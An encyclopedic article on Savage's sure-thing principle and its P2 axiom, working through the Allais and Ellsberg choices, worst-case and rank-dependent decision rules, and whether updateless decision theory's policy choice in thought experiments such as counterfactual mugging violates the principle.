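# Savage's Sure-Thing Principle and Updateless Decision Theory

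## What Savage's principle says, and the axiom he built on it

The sure-thing principle is a rule of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will bring. Under the rule, someone who would prefer an act if a certain event happened, and would also prefer it if the event did not happen, should prefer it even without knowing whether the event happens. The American statistician Leonard Savage named the principle and made it part of a theory, published in 1954, that derives probabilities and utilities (numbers for how good each outcome is to the agent) from preferences between acts alone. Since 2009, writers on the online forum LessWrong have proposed agents that settle on a whole plan in advance and do not revise it in response to what they observe. People disagree about whether such agents break Savage's principle and whether breaking it would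 be a fault.

Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), the revised edition of the 1954 book, starts with the example of a businessman considering whether to buy a property. The businessman believes the outcome of the next presidential election affects how attractive the purchase is. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican candidate was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win. So he buys without waiting for the result. Savage thought that hardly any other rule of choice outside logic was so readily accepted. The only rival he named was the assumption that preferences form an ordering, so that someone who likes f at least as much as g, and g at least as much as h, also likes f at least as much as h. He offered his rules mainly as norms people could use to check their own decisions, and conceded that they often fail as predictions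 of behaviour.

### States, outcomes, acts and P2

Savage formalizes the story by describing every decision in terms of states, outcomes and acts. A state is a way the world might be, described in every respect that matters to the decision, and an event is a set of states. An outcome (Savage's word is "consequence") is anything that may happen to the agent. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. His example is a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and an unbroken sixth that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good, and no omelette and five ruined eggs if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first yields a six-egg omelette if it is good and a five-egg omelette if it is rotten, with a saucer to wash either way. The agent ranks all acts by preference, including those that nobody will ever offer.

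The axiom that Savage built on the principle is the second of his seven postulates, P2. Take an event E and four acts f, g, f′ and g′ that meet these conditions:

- on E, f agrees with f′, and g agrees with g′;
- outside E, f agrees with g, and f′ agrees with g′.

Then the agent prefers f to g exactly when it prefers f′ to g′, and the same holds for indifference. So a preference between two acts must not depend on the outcomes in states where the acts agree.

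*The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) illustrates the axiom with a race between three horses. Winnings are in dollars.

| Winner | Act f | Act g | Act f′ | Act g′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Horse 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Horse 3 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

E is the event that horse 2 or horse 3 wins. Someone who prefers f to g has judged that two more dollars on horse 3 outweigh one dollar fewer on horse 2. Raising the payment on horse 1 from $3 to $4 in both acts does not affect that judgement, so P2 requires them to prefer f′ to g′. The choices that Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg used to challenge the axiom also change a shared payment.

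An agent that maximises expected utility always obeys P2. It values an act by multiplying the utility of each outcome by the probability of its state and adding up the products. Write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the probabilities that each horse wins and u for utility. Then

EU(f) − EU(g) = p₂[u(0) − u(1)] + p₃[u(7) − u(5)].

The term p₁u(3) appears in both totals and cancels. For f′ and g′, the term p₁u(4) cancels instead, leaving the same difference. If utility is measured in dollars, that difference is 2p₃ − p₂, so the agent takes f whenever horse 3 is more than half as likely to win as horse 2, whatever amount both acts pay on horse 1. The cancellation requires p₁ to be the same in both totals, which is true only if the choice of act doesn't influence the race.

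### From the axiom back to the businessman

P2 allows Savage to define what it means to prefer f to g *given* E. He changes the two acts outside E so that they agree there, leaves them unchanged on E, and considers which of the altered acts the agent prefers. There are many ways to make the acts agree outside E, but under P2 the agent's preference is the same for all of them.

Savage had a reason for this roundabout definition. The businessman asks what he would do if he *knew* who was going to win. A postulate in those words would introduce knowledge and possibility as undefined terms, and it would be useless in a proof without further postulates to govern them. Preferences between acts, by contrast, can be observed in choices, at least in principle. So Savage kept the sure-thing principle as a loose rule that suggests axioms, and he wrote P2 without any word for knowing, learning or time.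 In the formal theory, "given E" describes how the agent ranks certain acts now. The claim that it also describes what the agent would choose after learning E is an interpretation of the formalism, and updateless agents challenge that interpretation.

The informal principle follows from the definition in two steps. Let f be buying, g declining, and E a Republican victory. Suppose the businessman prefers f to g given E and also given not-E.

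1. Replace f with g on E only. The result is a hybrid act: decline if the Republican wins, buy if the Democrat wins. It agrees with f outside E, so his preference given E means that he prefers f to the hybrid.
2. Now replace f with g outside E as well, which turns the hybrid into g. The hybrid and g agree on E, so his other conditional preference means that he prefers the hybrid to g.

The businessman prefers f to the hybrid and the hybrid to g, so he prefers f to g. He could never carry out the hybrid, because he has to decide before the election, but the proof only requires him to rank it. Making the same replacement one event at a time extends the result to any finite number of mutually exclusive events.

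### How far P2 goes beyond the principle

The reverse derivation fails. Liu shows this in *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2* (2017) with two outcomes, a and b, and the four acts they allow. Here (a, b) is the act that yields a if E occurs and b otherwise. Liu's agent prefers (a, a) to (b, a), is indifferent between (b, a) and (a, b), and prefers (b, b) to (a, b). A traveller who would be happy with either Rome or Lisbon, but hates not knowing which it will be, has preferences like these.

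The traveller breaks P2, because she wants Rome on E if the trip goes to Rome outside E, and Lisbon on E if it goes to Lisbon outside E. But she does not break the informal principle as Liu formalises it. Liu counts an agent as preferring f to g given E only if the agent does so under *every* way of making the two acts agree outside E. The traveller therefore has no preference between Rome and Lisbon given E. The "if" part of the principle is never true of two different acts, so she cannot violate the principle. P2 is therefore strictly stronger. It adds that an agent always has a ranking of any two acts given any event, whatever would have happened outside that event. The summary of postulates at the end of Savage's book states P2 in that form.

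Baccelli and Hartmann, in *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2023), prove that P2 is equivalent to a principle of case-by-case reasoning. This does not contradict Liu, because they use an easier test for whether an agent prefers f in a given case, which makes their principle more demanding. The test needs only one way of making the acts agree elsewhere: if the agent prefers f to g on each event when some single act h fills in the rest, it must prefer f outright. With Rome as h, the traveller prefers Rome to Lisbon on E. Outside E, the acts (Rome, Lisbon) and (Lisbon, Lisbon) do not differ, so the principle requires her to prefer (Rome, Lisbon), but she does not. Anyone who rejects P2 but keeps the businessman's reasoning must hold, as she does, that the value of what happens in one case can depend on what would have happened in another.

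Savage also used the businessman's principle to motivate his third postulate, P3. It requires that, for any event an agent does not treat as virtually impossible, the agent prefers outcome x to outcome y given that event if and only if it prefers x to y overall. P3 depends on describing outcomes fully enough. A person going on a picnic might prefer a bathing suit to a tennis racket, then reverse the preference on hearing that there will be no water nearby. This looks like a violation of P3, but Savage answers that owning a bathing suit is not yet an outcome. The outcomes are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the others swim, and the news about the water does not change how the person ranks those.

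Neither postulate implies the other. Baccelli and Hartmann show that P3 amounts to ordinary dominance, the principle that an act that does at least as well as another in every case is at least as good overall. They combine it with P2 in a single condition, which they offer as a formal version of the whole sure-thing principle. Suppose that an Independent also runs for president. The businessman knows what buying and declining would each bring if the Republican wins, and he prefers the result of buying. He would rather not own the property if the Democrat wins and would rather own it if the Independent wins, but taking those two cases together, he prefers to buy. P3 alone doesn't settle the choice because buying is worse in one of those two cases, and P2 alone doesn't let him use his comparison of outcomes under the Republican. The combined condition implies that he should buy. Most decision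 theorists since Savage have nonetheless used "sure-thing principle" as a name for P2 alone.

### The independence axiom

Writers on LessWrong seldom mention P2. They argue about the independence axiom, which belongs to the earlier utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. That theory deals in lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with given probabilities. Mixing lottery P with lottery R in the proportion λ means holding P with probability λ and R with probability 1 − λ. For any lotteries P, Q and R and any λ above 0 and up to 1, the axiom requires that

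the agent prefers P to Q exactly when it prefers λP + (1 − λ)R to λQ + (1 − λ)R.

According to Fishburn and Wakker, von Neumann and Morgenstern never wrote down the independence condition, but they applied the mixing operation to whole classes of equally good lotteries. This makes sense only if swapping one lottery for an equally good one never changes the value of a mixture. The economist Jacob Marschak and the mathematician John Nash first published the condition in 1950.

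The horse race shows the match with P2. Suppose each horse has a one-third probability of winning. Then f is a mixture that pays $3 with probability one third and otherwise a fair coin toss between $0 and $7, while g pays $3 with probability one third and otherwise a fair coin toss between $1 and $5. The $3 prize corresponds to R, and under both axioms the agent should disregard it.

Independence and P2 differ in what they assume. Independence presupposes probabilities, while Savage starts with states that have no probabilities attached and uses P2, together with his other postulates, to show that the agent behaves *as if* it had probabilities. Without probabilities, P2 is also less restrictive than it looks. Fishburn and Wakker point out that, given a continuous ordering and at least three events that matter to the agent, P2 requires only that the agent score each event separately and add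 up the scores, which need not come from one utility function weighted by probabilities. An agent for whom a dollar is worth more when horse 1 wins than when horse 2 wins can satisfy P2, but it does not choose by lotteries, because it may value two bets with the same odds and prizes differently.

Fishburn and Wakker prove that independence and P2 are equivalent when probabilities are given, the agent cares only about the lottery that an act generates, every event with positive probability can be divided into less probable ones, and the agent's preferences form a continuous ordering. An argument about independence applies to P2 only where those conditions hold.

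### Agents that do not update

Updating means replacing prior probabilities with probabilities conditional on what the agent has observed, and using the new probabilities to choose. Suppose the agent hears that horse 1 has lost. The probabilities of the other two rise from one third to one half. The expected payoff of f exceeds that of g by a third of a dollar before the news and by half a dollar after it. Updating has divided the difference by two thirds, the prior probability of E, and dividing by a positive number cannot change which act has the higher expected payoff.

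A policy is a complete plan that assigns an action to every possible observation. Savage treated the choice of a policy as one decision, under the proverb "Look before you leap". He wrote that this idea is ridiculous when carried to its limit, since nobody could work out a single plan for a whole life, but he still thought it the right subject for the theory. He also worked out what it implies for someone who will learn whether E has happened before choosing between f and g. At the start, this person has four policies to choose from: f in either case, g in either case, f if E happens and g otherwise, or the reverse. Savage proved from P2 that, ties aside, the best of the four takes f on E exactly when the person prefers f to g given E, so in his framework the best policy matches the best choice given the news.

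Updateless decision theory (UDT) is of interest where they come apart. The programmer Wei Dai proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), as a design for a decision algorithm that never explicitly updates on its input. In its simplest form the rule is to choose the policy that maximises the sum over worlds of prior probability times utility,

Σ P(w) × U(w, π), summed over all worlds w,

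where U(w, π) is the utility of what happens in world w if the agent follows policy π. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), spells out the procedure. The agent makes this calculation before it receives any input, and afterwards it looks up what the winning policy prescribes for whatever input arrives.

Dai's original version used the prior to choose each action separately, and he later changed it to choose whole policies. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* explains why with a coin toss. The agent sees how the coin landed and asks for either $10 or $20, but it gets nothing if a simulation shows that it would have asked for a different sum had the coin landed the other way. An agent that optimises one action at a time may ask for $10 because it expects its counterpart to do so. An agent that compares policies chooses "always $20", which is worth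 $20, because "always $10" is worth $10 and the mixed policies are worth nothing. The payoff after heads depends on what the policy prescribes for tails, which Savage's four combined acts don't allow for.

Dai noted that the formula, which sums probability times utility over worlds, can represent an agent's preferences only if what it wants in one world is independent of what happens in the others. Where that fails, Dai's general version assigns a utility to each combination of histories, with one history per world, instead of summing over worlds. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, in *Understanding Trust* (2025), study versions of UDT that maximise expected utility. The LessWrong post *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) suggests instead that the agents with the least reason to change how they decide may be ones that violate independence. Whether an agent that chooses policies without updating violates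 the sure-thing principle is therefore a separate question from whether it has any reason to obey it.

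## The Allais and Ellsberg choices, and whether they count against the axiom

In May 1952, at a conference in Paris, the French economist Maurice Allais put some hypothetical choices to Savage, and Savage's answers contradicted his own axioms. *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* (Zappia, 2021) describes this test and a second one in February 1958, when Savage's answers to Daniel Ellsberg violated the axioms in a different way. Savage took back his answers to Allais but seems never to have taken back his answers to Ellsberg.

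### The Allais gambles

Savage discusses two choices from Allais. In the first, Gamble 1 pays $500,000 for certain, while Gamble 2 offers a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, Gamble 3 offers an 11% chance of $500,000 and Gamble 4 offers a 10% chance of $2,500,000, with nothing otherwise. Many people choose Gambles 1 and 4. In the first choice, they don't think a chance at a very large fortune makes up for even a small risk of missing a large one they could have for certain. In the second, the odds of winning are nearly equal, so they choose the bigger prize.

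To show the conflict with P2, Savage imagined a lottery with 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

In each choice, the two gambles pay the same on tickets 12 to 100. On the first eleven tickets, Gamble 3 pays the same as Gamble 1, and Gamble 4 pays the same as Gamble 2. P2 therefore requires anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 to prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

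No utility function can rescue the popular pattern. Write U for utility and set U($0) to zero. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that

U($500,000) > 0.1 U($2,500,000) + 0.89 U($500,000), so 0.11 U($500,000) > 0.1 U($2,500,000).

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means that

0.1 U($2,500,000) > 0.11 U($500,000).

The larger prize would have to be worth both more and less than 1.1 times the smaller one. Risk aversion, in the sense that each extra dollar matters less than the last, does not change this.

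The pattern also breaks the independence axiom, with $500,000 or $0 as the third lottery in the mixture. Independence has one advantage over P2 here, because it concerns only prizes and odds, not how the gambles are run. The table shows only one way to run them. If separate draws decided Gambles 3 and 4, they would share no column and P2 alone would not connect the two choices, but independence still would.

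Savage first chose Gambles 1 and 4 himself, and he wrote that he still felt drawn to them. He changed his mind because of the table, which showed that his choice would make no difference if the draw produced a ticket from 12 to 100. He therefore considered only the first eleven tickets. In both situations, he then had to decide whether to give up a gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He would not, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

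Savage thought he had corrected an error, and compared it to a mistake that involves no uncertainty. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to order a radio with it, because the new total of $2,228.41 seems hardly different. Then he realizes that he would never spend $93.85 on a radio if he already had the car.

The comparison works if the $500,000 on tickets 12 to 100 is like the price of the car, a large sum that makes a real difference look small. Defenders of the Allais pattern think the money also matters because it makes Gamble 1 a certainty. Savage's reasoning cannot settle the disagreement because, by his own description, it amounts to repeated use of the sure-thing principle, the principle in dispute. But he wrote that anyone who kept such preferences after thorough deliberation would have to abandon or modify the principle.

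### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 black and yellow balls in an undisclosed proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. The first choice is between bets I and II, and the second between bets III and IV.

| | Red (30) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II: black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
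| III: red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV: black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg found that people very often prefer I to II and IV to III. A smaller group prefers II to I and III to IV. Either pattern violates P2, because the two choices differ only in the yellow column, where the two bets within each choice pay the same.

Red has probability 1/3, black has some probability b, and yellow has 2/3 − b. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers I to II must believe that b is less than 1/3. Bet IV wins with probability 2/3 and bet III with probability 1 − b, so preferring IV to III requires b to be more than 1/3. No value of b satisfies both conditions if $100 has a higher utility than $0.

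No utility function fits the Allais choices at the stated probabilities, whereas Ellsberg's choices are inconsistent with any probability for black. Since the probability of black is not given, the independence axiom does not apply, and Ellsberg's choices count directly against P2.

The Ellsberg choices also bear on Savage's test of deliberation. Ellsberg questioned colleagues informally and gave them time to reconsider. The economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson obeyed the axioms. Jacob Marschak broke them cheerfully, while the statistician Howard Raiffa tended to break them and feel guilty about it. Several people, including Savage, thought the conflict through and kept the choices that broke the axioms.

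Zappia found no denial of this in Savage's publications or surviving letters. In 1962 Savage told the economist William Fellner that Ellsberg's ideas did not improve on his own theory as a guide to how people should choose. A year later he wrote that he trusted he would recognise a better system if one came along. Other people's reflections did not settle the matter either. Raiffa reported that subjects who had broken the axioms obeyed them once he suggested another way of looking at the bets, but Fellner found that many very intelligent people did not change their minds even after hearing an impartial account of both sides.

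### Choosing by the worst case

A person can make Ellsberg's choices by following the maxmin rule, which ranks bets by their lowest expected value across all the probabilities the person regards as possible. For this urn, b can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule an axiomatic basis in 1989.

| Bet | Possible chances of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
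| I: red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II: black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| III: red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| IV: black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The rule ranks I above II and IV above III, the usual pattern. It breaks P2 because adding a prize on yellow removes all uncertainty about the chance of winning a bet on black, since black and yellow balls always total 60, but introduces such uncertainty into a bet on red. A cruder rule that ranked bets only by their worst outcomes would not give this result, since every bet can pay nothing.

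Ellsberg proposed a milder rule that averages the worst case with the agent's best estimate, giving the estimate more weight the more the agent trusts it. Suppose the prize is worth 6 units of utility and the best estimate is that black and yellow are equally common. With a weight of one quarter on the estimate, bets I to IV score 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 4. With a weight of three quarters, they score 2, 1.5, 3.5 and 4. The gaps between I and II and between III and IV shrink as the weight on the estimate grows, and disappear when the estimate gets all the weight.

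Ellsberg imagined a follower of Savage objecting that a cautious chooser counts the bad possibilities twice, since his best estimate already includes them. The chooser answers that he would act on his estimate if the stakes were pennies, but when they are high he also wants to know how badly he could do if the estimate is poor. P2 implies that a best estimate contains everything about the evidence that should affect a choice, and the chooser disagrees.

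Maxmin conflicts with the businessman's case-by-case reasoning when a coin toss joins the two choices. A plan to bet on red if a fair coin lands heads and on black or yellow if it lands tails wins with probability (1/3 + 2/3)/2, which is one half. The opposite plan, black on heads and red or yellow on tails, wins with probability (b + 1 − b)/2, which is also one half for every value of b. Someone using maxmin is therefore indifferent between the plans before the toss, but prefers the first plan's bet once they know the result, whichever way the coin lands. They can reply that the uncertainty about b cancels between the second plan's two bets only while the result is unknown.

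The maxmin rule does not account for the Allais choices. Allais's gambles have exact probabilities, so each gamble has only one expected utility, and maxmin reduces to ordinary expected utility.

Infra-Bayesianism, a more general worst-case theory, came from researchers close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on updateless decision theory. Infra-Bayesian agents also hold sets of possible probabilities, and they choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. According to a commenter on *On The Independence Axiom*, Abram Demski was willing in 2025 to give up both independence and continuity for something like this.

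### Redescribing the outcomes

Elliott Thornley defends the axiom another way in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, by denying that the Allais pattern violates it. Someone who wins nothing after a 99% chance of a fortune may feel disappointed, while someone who expected to win nothing does not. Winning nothing and feeling that disappointment is a different outcome from winning nothing without it. Ticket 1 then gives different outcomes under Gambles 2 and 4, so neither P2 nor independence links the two choices.

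One can check this defence by calculating how much disappointment it requires. Choosing Gambles 1 and 4 is consistent with expected utility if d, the utility that the disappointment takes away, is greater than 10 U($2,500,000) − 11 U($500,000), which is positive. If someone values the larger prize at 1.2 times the smaller, d must be greater than the utility of $500,000. If they value it at twice the smaller, d must be greater than nine times that utility. The first figure is believable for some people, but the second is much harder to accept.

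Ihor Kendiukhov replies in the post that this method can excuse any choice. If whatever seems to cause a violation can be added to the description of the outcome, no choice violates the axiom. Savage had already recognized this problem. A pilot who risks his life on a stunt seems to act against the theory, but the stunt may be explained as advertising if he needs to convince colleagues of his courage. The explanation is less convincing if he needs only to prove his courage to himself. Savage thought no firm rule could say when such reinterpretation goes too far.

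Savage's own framework limits how much an outcome's description can include about what else might have happened. The agent must rank all acts, including one that yields "nothing, after almost certainly winning a fortune" on all 100 tickets. That act is impossible, because someone who gets nothing on every ticket could not have been almost certain to win a fortune. The more such detail the descriptions include, the more impossible acts the agent must rank.

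An experiment could also help test whether disappointment explains the Allais choices. One commenter suggested paying the prizes to a charity and making sure the chooser never learns the result, so that they can't be disappointed by it. Thornley knew of no such study. One reader said they would still choose the Allais pattern because they cared about the charity getting at least something. If many people who value the charity's money in proportion to its amount gave the same answer, disappointment could not be the whole explanation.

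### Kendiukhov's case for both patterns

Kendiukhov argues against the independence axiom, saying that both patterns are rational because a sensible agent judges its whole exposure to risk at once. On Allais, he says that how much an agent should risk in one part of a gamble depends on what the rest provides. It can take more risk with a large safety net and should be more careful without one. A commenter pointed out that people do the opposite. They play safe in the first choice, where the shared tickets pay $500,000, and take the risk in the second, where those tickets pay nothing.

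Another commenter, discussing a similar example, raised a further problem with the safety net metaphor. A safety net catches someone who falls, but the $500,000 on tickets 12 to 100 does nothing for the person who draws ticket 1. The argument is left with only the value of certainty, which can be practical, since a person who knows what is coming has fewer cases to plan for. But easier planning is a benefit that belongs in the description of the outcome, so this argument leads back to the defence of the axiom by redescription.

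For Ellsberg's urn, Kendiukhov relies on ergodicity economics, a programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters that judges gambles by how fast one person's wealth grows over time. Suppose someone repeatedly stakes a fraction f of their wealth on an even-money bet that wins with probability p. The long-run growth rate is

g(p) = p·log(1+f) + (1−p)·log(1−f).

Kendiukhov says that this function is concave in p, meaning that its graph bends downwards. The average growth rate over all possible urns would then be lower than the growth rate at the average probability, and an agent would have reason to avoid unknown odds. But for a fixed stake the formula rearranges to

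g(p) = log(1−f) + p·[log(1+f) − log(1−f)],

which is a straight line in p. With a stake of one fifth, growth is −0.223 per round if the bet always loses and 0.182 if it always wins. The average of the two is −0.020, exactly the growth rate when p is one half. The claimed penalty for unknown odds is zero. Growth is concave in the stake f, which is why there is a best stake, but the argument needs it to be concave in p.

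His second argument is that an agent can choose the best stake only if it knows the odds. That is true, but it compares an unknown urn with the same urn after its contents are revealed, whereas Ellsberg's subjects compare an unknown urn with known odds equal to its average. In their comparison, an agent that could learn the unknown urn's contents over many draws would do at least as well on average as one facing the known odds, and usually better. This is because the growth rate for each possible stake is a straight line in p, and the best growth rate at each p is the highest of those lines, so its graph bends upwards.

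Maximizing the growth rate of wealth does not produce the Allais pattern either. A person who does this maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth when gains multiply wealth, and expected money when gains add to it. Both Allais choices add a single cash prize, so the same measure applies to both, and no single utility function ranks Gamble 1 above Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 above Gamble 3. Expected money is higher for Gambles 2 and 4, which pay $695,000 and $250,000 on average, against $500,000 and $55,000 for Gambles 1 and 3.

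Kendiukhov could have used a better rule, which the philosopher Lara Buchak defends as rational. It starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function is the square of the probability, and $0, $500,000 and $2,500,000 have utilities 0, 1 and 2, then Gamble 1 is worth 1 and Gamble 2 is worth 0.99² + 0.1², or 0.9901. Gamble 3 is worth 0.11², or 0.0121, and Gamble 4 is worth 2 × 0.1², or 0.02. These values give the Allais pattern, and the calculation doesn't involve disappointment. An agent that follows this rule cares how outcomes are spread across the possibilities, as well as how good and how probable each one is. To show that this is irrational, a defender of independence has to argue that caring about the spread harms the agent.

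## Whether choosing policies violates the principle

An agent that follows the maxmin rule or Buchak's rule breaks P2 because of how it ranks acts. A different objection to updateless agents is that choosing whole policies breaks the principle even if the agent ranks those policies by expected utility. This objection usually starts from a thought experiment in which the policy that looked best before a coin toss looks bad after the coin lands.

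### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov imagines a visit from Omega, a being that never lies and can predict what you would do in situations that never arise. Omega has tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You hear of the deal only after the toss, so you had no chance to bind yourself to paying. You will never meet Omega again, so paying can't earn you anything later.

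| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Once the coin has come up tails, refusing leaves you $100 better off than paying. But before the flip, the policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950. A UDT agent therefore pays, while an agent that updates on the result and then picks the action with the highest expected value refuses.

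Choosing to pay doesn't violate P2, though it can look as if the agent prefers refusal on tails and then reverses itself because of what happens on heads. P2 only links choices between acts that agree outside some event, and these two policies differ on heads as well as on tails. To find out which the agent prefers given tails, Savage would first give them the same outcome on heads. If that outcome is $10,000, the agent wins $10,000 on heads under either policy, and the choice is between losing $100 on tails and losing nothing. The updateless agent prefers to lose nothing, whatever the shared outcome is. It pays Omega only because no available policy combines the prize with keeping the $100. The informal principle doesn't favour refusal either, since refusing is better given tails and paying is better given heads.

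Ranking policies by expected utility always obeys P2 in a case like this. Each policy fixes one outcome for heads and one for tails, so it is an act in Savage's sense, and any outcome that two policies share cancels when we compare their expected utilities, as it did in the horse race. A commenter on Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) makes the point more generally, arguing that a strategy is a function from things the agent doesn't control to things it cares about, which is all Savage's theorem requires of an act.

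Savage's result that the best policy matches the best choice given the news does fail. His proof assumes that what you do on tails has no effect on what you get on heads, but Omega's prediction creates that effect.

Another LessWrong commenter thought that counterfactual mugging, in a version with a $50 payment and a $1 million prize, broke the independence axiom. Not paying is better than paying, yet an even mixture of paying and the prize seemed better than an even mixture of not paying and the prize. The commenter then realised that the value of the prize depends on the choice between paying and not paying, so someone who refuses gets nothing whichever way the coin lands. Independence applies only if the third lottery, here the prize, is the same in both mixtures. If Omega handed over $1 million on heads whether or not the agent would pay, an updateless agent that maximises expected utility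 would keep its $50.

The case for paying also depends on the prior. One of Nesov's readers imagined a rival being, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If p is the probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about one third. Someone in the same discussion replied that a person who already knows Omega exists has little reason to give No-mega much weight. But that reply relies on updating on Omega's appearance, and UDT leaves open how much an updateless agent's prior should already contain.

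### When Omega asks on both sides

Chris Leong and a LessWrong user called Cousin_it independently devised a harder case for Savage's principle, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Leong restates the original version in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026). Omega tosses a coin, tells you the result and asks you for $100 whichever way the coin landed. Omega then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

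| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose you see heads. If Omega predicts that you would have paid on tails, you get $10,000 by refusing and $9,900 by paying. If it predicts that you would have refused, you get nothing by refusing and lose $100 by paying. Refusing is $100 better in both cases, and the same holds if you see tails. Someone who reasons like Savage's businessman would conclude that they should refuse, because they would refuse if they knew it was heads and also if they knew it was tails, and they would get nothing whichever way the coin lands.

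The same reasoning leads to the opposite choice when applied to policies. Always paying beats always refusing by $9,900 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so both the sure-thing principle and ordinary dominance favour it. Each mixed policy does $100 better than always paying if the coin lands one way, so dominance doesn't eliminate the mixed policies, but expected value does.

Each step of Savage's two-step proof replaces one act with another on a single event and leaves the outcomes elsewhere unchanged. The argument for refusing fails because each switch from paying to refusing gains $100 on one side of the coin but loses $10,000 on the other. If you always pay, you get $9,900 on either side. Switching to refusal on heads raises the heads outcome to $10,000 but lowers the tails outcome to −$100, because Omega's prize on tails depends on what you would do on heads. Switching to refusal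 on tails as well raises the tails outcome to zero but lowers the heads outcome from $10,000 to zero.

Leong's refined version replaces the prize with a penalty. Omega asks for only $1, but it does $1 million of damage to you if it predicted that you would have refused to pay had the coin landed the other way. It seals its prediction in an envelope before speaking to you. Leong intends this as a counterexample to consequentialism about decision trees, since an agent that ignores the other side of the coin suffers the damage however the coin lands. One reader objected that the self on the other side does not exist, so nobody gets punished. Another answered that Omega would have predicted this attitude, and the real person would suffer for it.

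A better objection is that an agent can pay while considering only what can still happen, if it treats its own choice as evidence about the envelope. After seeing heads, it reasons that someone who pays on heads would almost certainly pay on tails too, and that Omega has not opened the envelope yet. When a commenter raised this against the original version, Leong conceded it and suggested asking for $200 on tails, so that paying on heads would no longer guarantee paying on tails. The change weakens the evidence, but most people who would give up $100 for $10,000 would also give up $200.

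So the case is an argument against ignoring what you would do in the other outcome, but it doesn't show that anyone should sacrifice money for a world they know isn't real. *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes "all-upside" cases, where the agent that makes the decision also gets the benefit, from "mixed-upside" cases such as counterfactual mugging, where the benefit goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in. In mixed-upside cases, whether the exchange is good depends on the prior. Someone can therefore consistently pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma and refuse in counterfactual mugging.

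### Acts that influence the event

Savage's businessman was thinking about a presidential election, which his purchase could not affect. In 1982 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey changed the story to a mayoral election in which the businessman thinks that buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances. In *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2016), the computer scientist Judea Pearl adds that the businessman expects the Democrat to be a disaster for the city whether or not he buys the property.

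Suppose owning the property adds 1 unit to his utility whoever wins, a Democratic victory lowers his utility by 20, and buying raises the Democrat's chances from 40% to 60%. The expected utility of buying is then 1 − 0.6 × 20, or −11, and that of declining is −0.4 × 20, or −8. He therefore shouldn't buy the property, even though he would be glad to own it given either winner.

Colin Blyth, a mathematician, devised a guessing game with the same feature in 1972. In a version with simple numbers, you bet that a person drawn at random has some trait, and you choose whether to draw from group 1 or group 2. Among smokers, 70% of group 1 and 80% of group 2 have the trait. Among non-smokers, the figures are 10% and 20%. Group 2 is the better bet if the person smokes and also if the person doesn't. But if 90% of group 1 smoke and only 10% of group 2 do, you win 64% of the time with group 1 and 26%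 with group 2. Pearl thinks the game is a counterexample to Savage's principle. Blyth told him that Savage was concerned at first but later denied that it was one.

In both stories the choice changes how likely the event is. Jeffrey's remedy was to apply the principle only where states are independent of acts. Pearl considers this too restrictive, because it also excludes cases where acts and states go together without the act causing anything, as when educated people are likelier to seek a treatment. Pearl's condition for an event B and acts f and g is

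P(B | do(f)) = P(B | do(g)),

where do(f) means that somebody brings f about, as opposed to merely learning that f has occurred. If the condition holds, the expected utility of each act is an average over B and not-B with the same weights, so an act that is better in both cases must have the higher average.

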